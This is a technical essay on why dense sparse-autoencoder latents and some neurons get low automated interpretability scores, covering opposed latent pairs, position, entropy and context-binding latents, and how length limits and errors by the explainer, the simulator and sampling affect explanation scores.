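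Subtracting one partner's activations from the other's gives a single series with both negative and positive values. If the underlying quantity is positive about as often as it is negative, each latent can fire on up to half of all tokens while representing only that quantity. Explaining the two latents separately hides their connection, since each explainer is given examples from only one side of the scale.

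Latents can also pool concepts, firing when any one of them is present, at least in artificial data. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on synthetic activations made from 128 known concepts. They compared each latent with the single concept, the "or" of two concepts and the "and" of two concepts that matched it best, using separate data to choose each match and to measure it. Among the quarter of latents that contributed most to the total activation, the average correlation was 0.62 for "or", 0.45 for a single concept and 0.14 for "and". For the other latents, the figures were 0.36, 0.27 and 0.07. A latent can contribute a lot without firing often, so this is only indirect evidence about dense latents. Some dense latents may represent neither a single concept nor a fixed pool of concepts, including ones that Sun and colleagues found to follow different topics in different texts.

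### Scores at different densities

If strength were the only problem, scores should fall only a little up to a density of about 50% and then drop steeply. The published evidence is too indirect to test this properly, partly because researchers often average scores over all of an SAE's latents.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who evaluated more than 200 SAEs in *SAEBench*, warned that the usual measures of training progress can miss uninterpretable high-frequency latents. Their interpretability score is a judge's accuracy at predicting which sequences activate a latent. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the judge classifies 14 windows of 21 tokens each, and a window counts as active if any token in it exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum. If a latent passes that level on 10% of tokens independently, about 89% of random windows would be active.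 Real firings tend to clump together, which would lower this figure, but most random windows could still be active and so fail to serve as negative examples. The score also ignores how strongly a latent fires, which an on/off explanation of a dense latent leaves out too.

Very dense latents are also too rare to have much effect on an average score. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, typically only 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fired more than 90% of the time, though the share reached 10.18% in the most extreme SAE. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the typical share is three to seven latents, and a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that averaging over uniformly sampled latents can mislead for this reason, and explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

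Zhang and Wang sorted latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. Their judge ranked three examples by activation strength, using only the explanation. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, against about 17% by guessing. To check whether firing frequency explained the gap, they paired dominant latents with less dominant ones that fired about equally often. The gap was 1.6 percentage points before matching and 2.1 after.

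Matching latents on firing frequency did not shrink the gap, so frequent firing was probably not the main reason for the lower accuracy. Density may therefore do little to lower accuracy on tests that measure activation strength directly. But about 30% of the dominant latents had no match and were left out of the comparison. These probably included many of the densest ones, since few less dominant latents fire as often.

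*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a larger effect in a protein model. It scored each latent by showing a judge four windows that activate the latent and one intruder. In an early comparison that used a high-frequency band, almost no latent was clearly interpretable. The researchers then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and the judge beat chance on 61 of 141. This test involves no written explanation, so a poor explainer can't have caused the failures at high frequency. But it assumes that the activating windows visibly share something the intruder lacks, which may not be true of a graded latent that fires almost everywhere.

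*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports how well classifiers predicted latents from numerical summaries of whole texts. It separates the results into frequency bands because baseline accuracy depends on frequency, which could make comparisons fairer. Very specific and very generic latents seemed harder to predict, but latents within the same band also differed widely, so density would be a poor substitute for looking at the individual latent.

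Training SAEs to have fewer dense latents can also raise scores. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* describes a training penalty designed to do this, but a reader objected in a comment that the dense latents may correspond to something the model really represents densely. If so, splitting them into sparser latents could improve the interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model. The formality latent would become separate latents for messages, news and contracts, each easy to explain, but none of them would show that the model represents formality.

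## What dense features have been found to represent

Whether SAE training should discourage dense latents depends partly on where they come from. Sun and colleagues ran a retraining experiment to look for the source of dense latents, then tried to work out what the latents represent.

### Removing the dense directions

Researchers trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They then set the model's activations to zero along the directions of all the SAE's dense latents and trained a second SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained a third SAE after removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents. The second SAE had far fewer dense latents than either of the others, with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training made no difference, because the number of dense latents leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

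The original dense latents did not come back, as expected, because their directions had been removed, but few new ones replaced them. If SAE training produced a roughly fixed number of dense latents regardless of the activations, the second SAE should have had about as many as the first. So the cause is a small set of directions in the model's activations. The experiment can't show whether the model uses those directions for anything.

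An individual dense latent may not be a natural thing to explain. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn dense latents that span the same space, but that the individual latents differ. Suppose the model tracks position in the sentence and position in the paragraph. Both matter on almost every token, so the sparsity penalty gives the SAE little reason to use a separate latent for each. If the two quantities were uncorrelated and a latent mixed them equally, it would correlate with each at only 0.71. An explanation that named one of them would describe only half of what the latent represents, though it might perfectly fit a latent from a different seed.

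### Why dense latents come in pairs

Sun and colleagues call their measure of opposed pairs the antipodality score. For latent $i$, with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, it is

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where the cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. If a latent's best match has cosines of −0.97 and −0.96, the score is 0.93. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score high, but the researchers checked for these and found none. Dense latents also formed opposed pairs in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token.

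Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived the pairing of opposite latents for the simplest case, an SAE that encodes a single quantity and is penalized for its total activation. The SAE can subtract a constant first, so the penalty on each token is the distance between the quantity and that constant. The total penalty is smallest when the constant is the median. If the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of tokens, the median is that minimum, every other value lies above it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two opposite latents.

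The counting latent from the previous section rises from 0 to 127 over a text, so its average activation is 63.5. If the SAE first subtracts 63.5 and uses one latent for each half of the text, the average total activation falls to 32. An SAE trained this way would therefore replace the count with two latents, one that is strongest at the start of the text and fades toward the middle, and one that grows from the middle to the end.

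In this theory, neither member of a pair needs to fire on more than half of tokens, and Dorrell points out that Sun and colleagues' dense latents stay below that level. Zhang and Wang found a few latents that fire more than 90% of the time, but the theory covers one quantity in isolation, and a real SAE encodes many at once.

Dorrell also reports that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative. Zhu (2026) presents AbsTopK, an SAE that allows negative latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another, which needs half as many latents to represent opposite pairs of features. With such SAEs, one explanation could cover both a latent's positive and negative activations. OpenAI's scoring procedure would first have to change, because it sets negative activations to zero before passing activations to the explainer.

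### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, to study what dense latents represent. They ran automated tests on the dense latents at every layer of the 2B model and sorted those that passed into six classes.

| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful-word | How well part of speech predicts firing (AUC) | above 0.75 |
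| Position | Rank correlation with distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | above 0.4, ignoring sign |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens with the same first character | at least 90% |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction in the ten output directions that least affect the next token | above 0.2 |
| Context-binding | Share of steering changes that go the intended way | above 75% |
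| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the first principal component | above 0.75 |

The researchers set the cutoffs by judgment. A few latents passed two tests, so they ranked the classes to break ties. The classes tend to occur at different depths. Latents in early layers mostly track words and positions, those in middle layers track ideas in the text, and those in the last layers help control the model's output. A description based on the visible text is therefore likely to work better for an early dense latent than for a late one.

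### Parts of speech and positions

Latents that fire on meaningful words are the easiest to explain. Sun and colleagues recorded the activations of dense latents on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, an English text collection that labels every word's part of speech. Single categories such as "verb" were poor predictors of when a latent fired. A combined category of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs did better, with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

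AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For a yes/no predictor, it is the average of the share of firing tokens that belong to the category and the share of silent tokens that don't. If both shares are 80% and the latent fires on 30% of tokens, the correlation between category and firing is 0.57. Variation in activation strength lowers the correlation to about 0.49 if the standard deviation of the nonzero activations is half their mean. A language model can easily pick out nouns and verbs, so almost any simulator should be able to use the explanation "fires on content words" and score far above the GPT-2 XL average.

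The description is still only approximate. In one pair from layer 2, the first latent fires on content words and its partner fires on function words such as "the" and "in". But the partner also fires on proper nouns, which count as meaningful in the combined category.

Position latents have equally short descriptions. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, Sun and colleagues compared how far the model's activations pointed along each latent's direction with the distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the text. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model.

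The rank correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, even if the relationship isn't linear. At the cutoff of 0.4, position accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a simulator that knew every token's position could still score poorly on a latent that barely meets the cutoff.

The distances are also proxies for what the latents track. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond when the researchers inserted extra newlines as formatting, so "distance from the start of the paragraph" describes it slightly better than "distance from the last newline". A language model can probably tell a real paragraph break from a stray newline, but only if the break is in the excerpt. In a test with 21-token windows, like the one in SAEBench, the start of the paragraph is often out of view. For a latent that tracks position in the whole text, there is hardly any evidence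 in the window of whether it came from token 100 or token 900. The simulator can interpret the description, which is true, but the excerpt lacks the information needed to apply it.

### What the model is about to write

Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token. To find them, Sun and colleagues calculated which next tokens each latent makes more or less likely. They found 114 at the last layer, of which 21 were dense, making up 20% of all dense latents there. One dense alphabet latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Other alphabet latents are narrower, such as one for tokens that start with "br", which fires on only 0.6% of tokens.

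OpenAI's explainer would have trouble finding the description "affects whether the next token starts with R", even though it is a good short one. The explainer is given the tokens on which the latent fires, and these need not have anything in common. The pattern is in the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses, which the explainer is never given.

Even with the right description, the latent's activity is hard to simulate. The simulator has access to the token that actually came next, but the latent fires far more often than R-words occur. Suppose the latent always fires at the same strength, 3% of tokens come just before an R-word, and the latent fires on all of them. A simulator that predicted activity only on those tokens would score about 0.40. To score higher, it would also have to identify the many places where an R-word could have come next but the writer chose something else.

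Nullspace latents depend on the coming prediction in a less obvious way. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions in the activations, called the near-nullspace, barely change these scores. At the last layer, 0.4% of latents have at least a fifth of their encoder direction in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three quarters of these latents are dense, and those dense ones make up 40% of all dense latents in the layer.

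A large activation component in the unembedding's nullspace has almost no direct effect on the token scores, but it makes the model less certain because the model rescales its activations to a standard overall size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the activations that affects the scores has length 3 and the nullspace part, at right angles to it, has length 4, for a total length of 5. Without the nullspace part, the total would be 3, so the part that affects the scores would be 5/3 times as large after rescaling. If two candidate tokens had scores 2 apart, the gap would grow to 3.3, and the higher-scoring token's share of their combined probability would rise from 88% to 97%.

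Sun and colleagues found this effect for one pair of latents. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the next-token probabilities are spread. Entropy changed much less when they held the rescaling fixed. The pair's activation also correlated strongly with entropy in ordinary text. Other nullspace latents hardly affected entropy, and they have no tested description.

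The pair that does track entropy can be explained in a few words as "fires when the model is unsure what comes next" (or "sure", for the partner). A simulator could guess some of the pattern from the text alone, since the next token is usually easy to predict in the middle of a familiar name and hard at the start of a sentence. But it has to estimate another model's uncertainty on every token. Running a language model over the text and calculating the entropy directly would be more accurate, but OpenAI's procedure doesn't include that step.

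### Latents whose topic changes with the document

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. When two of them form a pair, the active one often switches when the subject changes. In one document, a latent in layer 12 seemed to correspond to facts about a casino, and its partner to the search for a buyer. In another document, the same two latents seemed to correspond to healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents because each seems to become tied to one of the current document's main ideas.

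Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash explained the casino latent from five excerpts at a time. When all five came from one document, its explanations were specific, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or trauma in children. When they came from different documents, its explanations were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Top-activating excerpts usually come from different documents, so the standard procedure would tend to produce vague explanations.

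A steering experiment tested whether the latents influence what the model writes. The researchers gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens, noted the passages on which each latent in a pair had fired, and let the model continue. Gemini judged which latent's passages the continuation resembled more, with "unclear" as a third option. The researchers then had Gemma continue the same text while pushing its activations toward one latent or the other, at twice the strength seen earlier in the text. For two of the pairs, 81.5% and 76.5% of the changes in Gemini's judgment were in the intended direction.

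For the eleven pairs examined most closely, Gemini's verdict was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison passages came from the same document, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. This is consistent with the latents changing what they represent, but some of the gap would appear even if they didn't. Whatever the latent represents, the continuation of an article about a casino will usually resemble other passages from that article more than passages about healthcare.

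The steering changes are better evidence because both sets of passages come from the same document, but they are still inconclusive. The casino facts and the healthcare passage might share an unnamed abstract property, and steering toward that property would also bring back the right topic. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

If the binding is arbitrary, no fixed list of topics can describe these latents. "Follows one of the document's two main themes" is short enough but doesn't specify which theme. Suppose the latent fires on half of all tokens at constant strength, and the simulator divides every document perfectly into its two themes. Its expected score would be zero if it had to guess which theme activates the latent, and 0.5 if it could pick correctly in three quarters of documents. A longer description would not help much, but a few activations from the start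 of each document would reveal the right theme.

### The first principal component

The last class has no useful description in words. The first principal component is the direction along which a model's activations vary most. An SAE could greatly reduce its reconstruction error by using dense latents to represent the few directions with the most variance, and *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported that dense latents align with such directions. Sun and colleagues found that this is only partly true. One pair of opposed latents covers most of the first component, but other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components. "Measures the first principal component" is exact, but it doesn't identify anything in a text that a simulator could use to predict activations.

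Changing the dictionary size or the number of latents active per token did not remove this pair of dense latents or add many more like it. More extreme settings, however, do seem to produce extra dense latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found many of them in SAEs for GPT-2 small that used 512 latents per token, and some signs of them at 256. These latents seemed noticeably less interpretable, and explanation scores were somewhat lower in the same range of settings.

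### Features or artifacts

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. They suspect some of the rest are noisy sums of sparse features, and they have no reliable way to separate these from truly dense ones. Most of their interpretations also come from one kind of SAE on one model.

That leaves room for the view in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, that many dense latents may result from a gap in the training objective. The usual penalty for these SAEs charges for the number of latents active on each token. Averaged over many tokens, this is the sum of the latents' densities. The cost is the same whether all latents fire rarely or a few fire constantly and the others make up for it. Their alternative adds a charge that grows with the square of density. Writing $\omega_i$ for the density of latent $i$,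 the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right),$$

where $\omega_0$ is the density at which the extra charge equals the ordinary one. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens costs $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. Four latents that fire on 10% each cost 0.8 in total. Under the old penalty, both options cost 0.4.

On a larger Gemma model, the new penalty removed most of the dense latents and made the SAE's reconstructions only slightly less accurate. Smith and colleagues found no clear change in interpretability when they weighted all latents equally. When they weighted latents by firing frequency, the new SAEs tended to be more interpretable than the standard version. With either penalty, latents that fired more often were generally less interpretable than others in the same SAE.

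The example with four latents also shows the method's main weakness, which its inventors point out. Training may split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that some dense latents may be meaningful and others not, in which case a penalty on density alone would also penalize the meaningful ones.

The reader who objected to the penalty in a comment also called it ad hoc. One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training methods often work well, provided the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure that. That doubt seems justified for dense latents, because a position or entropy latent can score poorly even when the model uses it and its explanation is correct.

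A note by Brian Chen and Joshua Batson in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) supports the view that many dense features are meaningful. They looked at the ten densest in a dictionary of 30 million features and found plausible readings for six. Most of the six concerned grammar or tokenization, such as content words, commas, newlines and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. They had expected training to split such broad features into narrower ones in a dictionary this large. The readings are informal, and Anthropic asks readers to treat them as preliminary.

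Chen and Batson found no opposed pairs among the dense features of a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the computations a model performs, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one point. A feature can therefore be dense without being half of a pair, and whether dense features form pairs seems to depend on whether they come from an SAE or a transcoder.

In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues take a position between the two camps, arguing that part of the model's activity is dense and important but unsuited to a sparse dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they added a 24-dimensional channel alongside the SAE to carry that part, which cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing what the channel carried multiplied the model's prediction error by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components multiplied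 it by 2.8, even though the two sets of directions nearly coincide. An average explanation score for the remaining latents would leave out those 24 dimensions, however much the model depends on them.

The same removal took a topic classifier from 98.7% accuracy to chance. Several of Sun and colleagues' context-binding pairs come from the same layer of the same model, so this result suggests another interpretation of them. If 24 dimensions together encode topic consistently across documents, a single direction among them could separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Each latent would then seem to change meaning between texts, although it was one coordinate in a fixed representation of topic. The evidence is weak, since removing the component damages the model so badly that the classifier might fail for other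 reasons. But if this interpretation is right, these latents would need a joint explanation, and a separate sentence for each would miss what they represent.

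## Telling a bad explanation from a feature with no short explanation

A low score on one of these latents could mean that nobody has written the right sentence yet, or that no sentence of reasonable length would do. To separate the two possibilities, it helps to imagine a perfect simulator, which understands plain English and never makes a mistake in applying a description to a text. Let $r(e)$ be the score that explanation $e$ would get from this simulator over a whole corpus. The best score that any explanation of at most $L$ words can reach is then

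$$R(L) = \max_{|e| \le L} r(e).$$

$R(L)$ can't fall as $L$ grows, because a higher limit still allows every shorter explanation. A feature has a short explanation if $R(L)$ is high at a small $L$.

An explanation's score is meaningful only if the simulator interprets the explanation as plain English. A simulator that had memorized every activation in GPT-2 XL could score 1 from "neuron 136 of layer 10". Every neuron would then have a five-word explanation with a perfect score, but a human reader would learn nothing from it about what the neuron responds to.

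### The score-against-length curve

Nobody can calculate $R(L)$ for a real neuron, but it is easy to calculate for invented features. In the table below, each trigger occurs on a different 1% of tokens, all triggers are equally strong, and naming one takes two words. No broader category covers several of them. The last column shows the latent that counts tokens from the start of the text.

| Word limit | One trigger | Five triggers | Forty triggers | Counting latent |
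|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The counting latent is as easy to describe as the feature with one trigger, since "rises steadily" is enough. The explanation "fires on every token after the first" is more than three times as long but scores 0.15. So a low score on a dense feature may have nothing to do with the length limit.

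Real graded features are rarely so tidy. For a position latent that barely meets the cutoff Sun and colleagues used, the curve would reach about 0.4 within a few words and stay there until the explanation also covered whatever else activates the latent. If the link between their context-binding latents and topics really is arbitrary, the curve stays near zero for explanations of any practical length.

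The feature with forty triggers has a complete explanation, but it is 80 words long, and even reaching a score of 0.7 takes 50 words. The claim that a feature has "no short explanation" therefore means little without a word limit and a target score.

How much longer an explanation should be for the sake of accuracy is a separate question. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey treated a similar trade-off as a compression problem in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024). They judged an SAE by how many bits it takes to send a network's activations to someone who has the dictionary. For SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits, the latents that gave the shortest description stood for line segments, rather than whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

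They counted bits for activations, not words of English, but the same accounting works for the explanation of a single feature. If the prediction errors roughly follow a bell curve, predictions that correlate at $r$ with $N$ activations save about

$$-\frac{N}{2}\log_2(1-r^2)$$

bits when someone sends those activations to a fixed precision. On a test set of 640 tokens, naming a second trigger of the five-trigger feature saves about 128 bits. Two English words cost perhaps 20, so the second trigger is worth naming. For the feature with forty triggers, naming a second one saves only 7 bits. On 64,000 tokens it would save about 730, so the long explanation is worth writing for someone who needs to predict a lot of text. The bell curve is a poor fit for activations that are mostly zero, and these figures are only rough.

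### Four causes of a shortfall

Suppose the explainer writes $e$, a real simulator would score it at $r_\sigma(e)$ over the whole corpus, and the score on the actual test excerpts is $\hat{r}$. The distance from a perfect score splits into four parts:

$$1-\hat{r} = \underbrace{1-R(L)}_{\text{length limit}} + \underbrace{R(L)-r(e)}_{\text{explainer error}} + \underbrace{r(e)-r_\sigma(e)}_{\text{simulator error}} + \underbrace{r_\sigma(e)-\hat{r}}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

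For the feature with five triggers, a six-word limit leaves room to name three, which allows a score of up to 0.77. The explainer names only one, so the best possible score drops to 0.44. The simulator misses some occurrences of that trigger, which lowers the score to 0.30, and an unlucky set of excerpts lowers it to 0.25. The researcher sees only this final score, but the shortfall of 0.75 consists of 0.23 from the length limit, 0.33 from the explainer, 0.14 from the simulator and 0.05 from sampling.

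The last two parts can be negative. A lucky set of excerpts raises the score. A simulator can also raise it if it has learned how neurons usually behave and guesses well where a description is vague.

Sampling noise can be large for a single rare feature. In 640 tokens, the five-trigger feature fires about 32 times, about six of them on the trigger the explainer named. If one draw of excerpts has four such tokens and another has nine, the same explanation scores 0.35 on the first and 0.52 on the second. Over hundreds of neurons these errors mostly cancel, so noise can't explain why the average on GPT-2 XL was so low.

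Choosing a different kind of test text, for example by adding more top-activating excerpts, changes how common each trigger is, and so every term in the equation. The split therefore makes sense only for one way of choosing texts at a time.

### What a failed search shows

Apart from noise and lucky guesses by the simulator, no explanation can score above $R(L)$, so each explanation's score is a lower bound on it. One high-scoring explanation shows that the feature has a good explanation and that any earlier low-scoring ones were bad. A series of low scores is much weaker evidence that no good explanation exists.

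The first description tried for a neuron can be misleading. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, 2024) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers generated many candidate descriptions for every neuron and kept the one that scored highest. One neuron fired on a shareholder notice in capital letters, a Russian message about datasets, a bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Five candidate descriptions scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The first was about "technical or context-specific words", and the one that scored 0.86 was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Anyone who had stopped at the first candidate would have had a very low score and a set of excerpts with nothing visibly in common, which is also what they would see with a highly polysemantic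 neuron.

If all five had failed, the neuron could still have had a good short description. If an explainer finds the right one in 5% of its attempts, there is a 28% chance that 25 attempts will all miss it. If the right description depends on a trigger that never appears in the excerpts, the explainer might never find it, however many attempts it makes.

Choi and colleagues found that the average score of the best of $k$ descriptions follows a power law in $k$. The curve rises fast at first and then levels off toward a ceiling, and a fit to the first 25 attempts correctly predicted the next 25. The ceiling depends on the explainer. When they trained the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on its own best descriptions, the ceiling rose even though the neurons were the same, and the original explainer needed about 150 attempts to match 50 from the trained one. The first ceiling was therefore a limit on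 that explainer's guesses, not on how well anyone could describe the neurons, so it shouldn't be used as an estimate of $R(L)$.

Testing every possible explanation is impractical, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{60}$ strings of 15 words. For some restricted kinds of explanation, one can prove an upper limit on the score. One such kind treats all the tokens on which a dense feature fires alike. But a different kind of sentence might still score higher.

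Keeping the best of many descriptions also inflates the score a little, because it favors those that happen to suit the test excerpts. Choi and colleagues rescored the selected descriptions for 100 neurons on fresh excerpts, and the scores changed by only 0.04 on average.

### Changing the explainer

Researchers can separate the four causes more easily by changing one part of the procedure and holding the rest fixed. If a better explainer raises the score with the same simulator, word limit and test texts, the difference was due to explainer error.

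In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, explanations scored poorly partly because of the explainer's limitations. Average scores were higher with more capable explainer models, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Scores also rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations against counterexamples.

A year later, the comparison with people had the opposite result. Choi and colleagues had four experts write descriptions for a few neurons, then chose the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest to describe 100 random neurons. This annotator worked from the same excerpts as the automated explainer, could test drafts on the simulator, and wrote about three descriptions per neuron in a total of around 3.6 minutes. The automated explainer had 25 attempts. Choi and colleagues then tested the best descriptions from each on new excerpts.

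| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B, prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The automated explainer leads partly because it had 25 attempts compared with three, but the result still shows that a small model can match an expert on this test if it gets many guesses. Explainers have improved a great deal since then.

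Neurons that were hard for the expert to explain also tended to be hard for the automated explainer. Those neurons may have no short explanation, but the expert and the explainer saw the same excerpts and were scored with the same simulator, so a trigger missing from the excerpts would have lowered both scores. Their agreement would be much better evidence that a neuron has no short explanation if they had looked at different data.

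Two seemingly obvious improvements to the explainer lowered the scores: asking it to reason step by step and adding more worked examples to the prompt. Choi and colleagues suspect that both made the candidate explanations too similar. Varied candidates are valuable when only the best one counts, but a lack of variety can't explain why extra examples also lowered the scores when the explainer had a single attempt.

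An explainer can also run its own experiments. SAGE, an agent introduced in 2025 to explain SAE latents, writes several rival explanations, designs texts to test them, runs the model on those texts and revises the explanations based on the activations. Its explanations predicted activations more accurately than those of earlier methods. Because it starts with several explanations, the agent is less likely to settle on the first theme it finds. It can still miss a trigger that none of its explanations would lead it to test.

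### Changing the simulator

The two rows of the table above use the same 100 neurons and the same descriptions, so the difference between them comes from the simulator. Changing the simulator changed the score of the automated descriptions by 0.23, several times the gap between the expert's score and the automated explainer's.

Choi and colleagues wanted a faster simulator because prompting a large model was too expensive for 458,752 neurons with many candidate descriptions each. They trained the 8B Llama model to output a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token, given a description. The first version learned from randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,000 neurons. They used it to find the best descriptions for another 2,000, then trained the final version on those descriptions.

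A simulator trained this way might learn meanings for the explainer's phrases that a human reader would not infer. If the explainer tends to write "technical terms" for neurons that fire on, say, closing brackets, the simulator could learn to predict closing brackets from that phrase, and a description that misleads a human would score well. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their table suggests that it was not the main source of the gain. The expert's descriptions improved by 0.21, almost as much as the automated ones, and the expert didn't write with those learned meanings. The expert did tune drafts on the trained simulator, but three drafts per neuron gave little opportunity to exploit its quirks.

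The simulator may also have learned what makes Llama's neurons fire in general, regardless of the description it is given. A simple control would be to give it the description of a different neuron and see how much of the score remains.

Even the score of 0.61 came from a favorable test set, which had 20 of each neuron's top-activating excerpts and only five random ones. On this test, scores in most layers clustered near or above 0.5, whereas OpenAI's had clustered near 0. In seven of the 32 layers, the scores had two separate peaks. Two kinds of neuron could produce this pattern, but so could a single kind, if the explainer either finds the right idea or misses it entirely, as it did with the word fragments.

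### Changing the length limit or the feature

Raising the word limit tests the first term of the equation. If the five-trigger feature's score rises from 0.44 to 0.62 when the limit doubles from two words to four, the limit was lowering its score. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. The explainer may have padded its sentence instead of adding a trigger, or the simulator may have failed to use all of the longer description. So this test, too, can't rule out that a longer explanation would help.

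Invented features avoid this problem because the rule behind them is known. Bills and colleagues wrote 19 "neuron puzzles", each with example texts and a correct description. These descriptions are short, so the length limit can't be why an explainer fails on a puzzle. If the correct description scores badly, the fault is in the simulator or the score. Zhang and Wang wrote the explanations for their artificial features themselves, so when a scoring test didn't rate the correct one above the others, an explainer couldn't have caused the failure.

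People write such puzzles about concepts they already have words for. An explainer that solves all of them could still fail to explain a neuron whose concept has no common name, which is one of the two cases OpenAI was worried about.

Researchers can also keep the scoring procedure fixed and change the network. OpenAI trained models with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its output, and explanation scores improved. The explainer and simulator were the same, so the neurons had become easier to describe, at least for GPT-4.

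### Locating the mismatch

A single correlation can't show whether a description is too broad or too narrow. *FADE: Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features* (Puri et al., 2025) replaces it with four measures. Clarity is how much more strongly the feature fires on texts that a language model writes to fit the description than on ordinary texts. Responsiveness is how much more it fires on natural texts that contain the described concept than on those that don't. Purity is how consistently its strongest activations occur on texts with the concept. Faithfulness is how much of the concept appears in the model's output when researchers amplify or suppress the feature.

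Suppose a feature responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, but its description mentions only Socrates. Clarity is high because new texts about Socrates activate the feature, but purity is low because half of the strong activations are about Los Angeles. The "don't stop" neuron has low clarity when it is described as "the word 'stop'", because most new sentences with "stop" don't activate it. The explainer should add Los Angeles to the first description and narrow the second.

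Low purity alone doesn't distinguish a bad explanation from a feature with no short explanation. If half of the strong activations don't fit the description, that half could come from one trigger the description omits or from thirty-nine rarer ones.

### Neurons with one main job

In late 2026 several researchers went back to neurons with much stronger tools than OpenAI had in 2023, and concluded that most of them are simpler than their scores had suggested. Part of the change is in what they count as one thing to explain. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two terms,

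$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z),$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers that reaches the layer, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first term acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second term can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative. The two signs can go with different texts. Choi and colleagues show a neuron that is most negative on the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound) and most positive on words such as "Eastern" in "Eastern Sierra". They describe the two signs separately, and researchers now call each sign a pole of the neuron.

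*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% combine two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates come from what the essay calls preliminary audits.

The figure is higher for poles than it would be for whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main function in about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would have two main functions, one for each pole.

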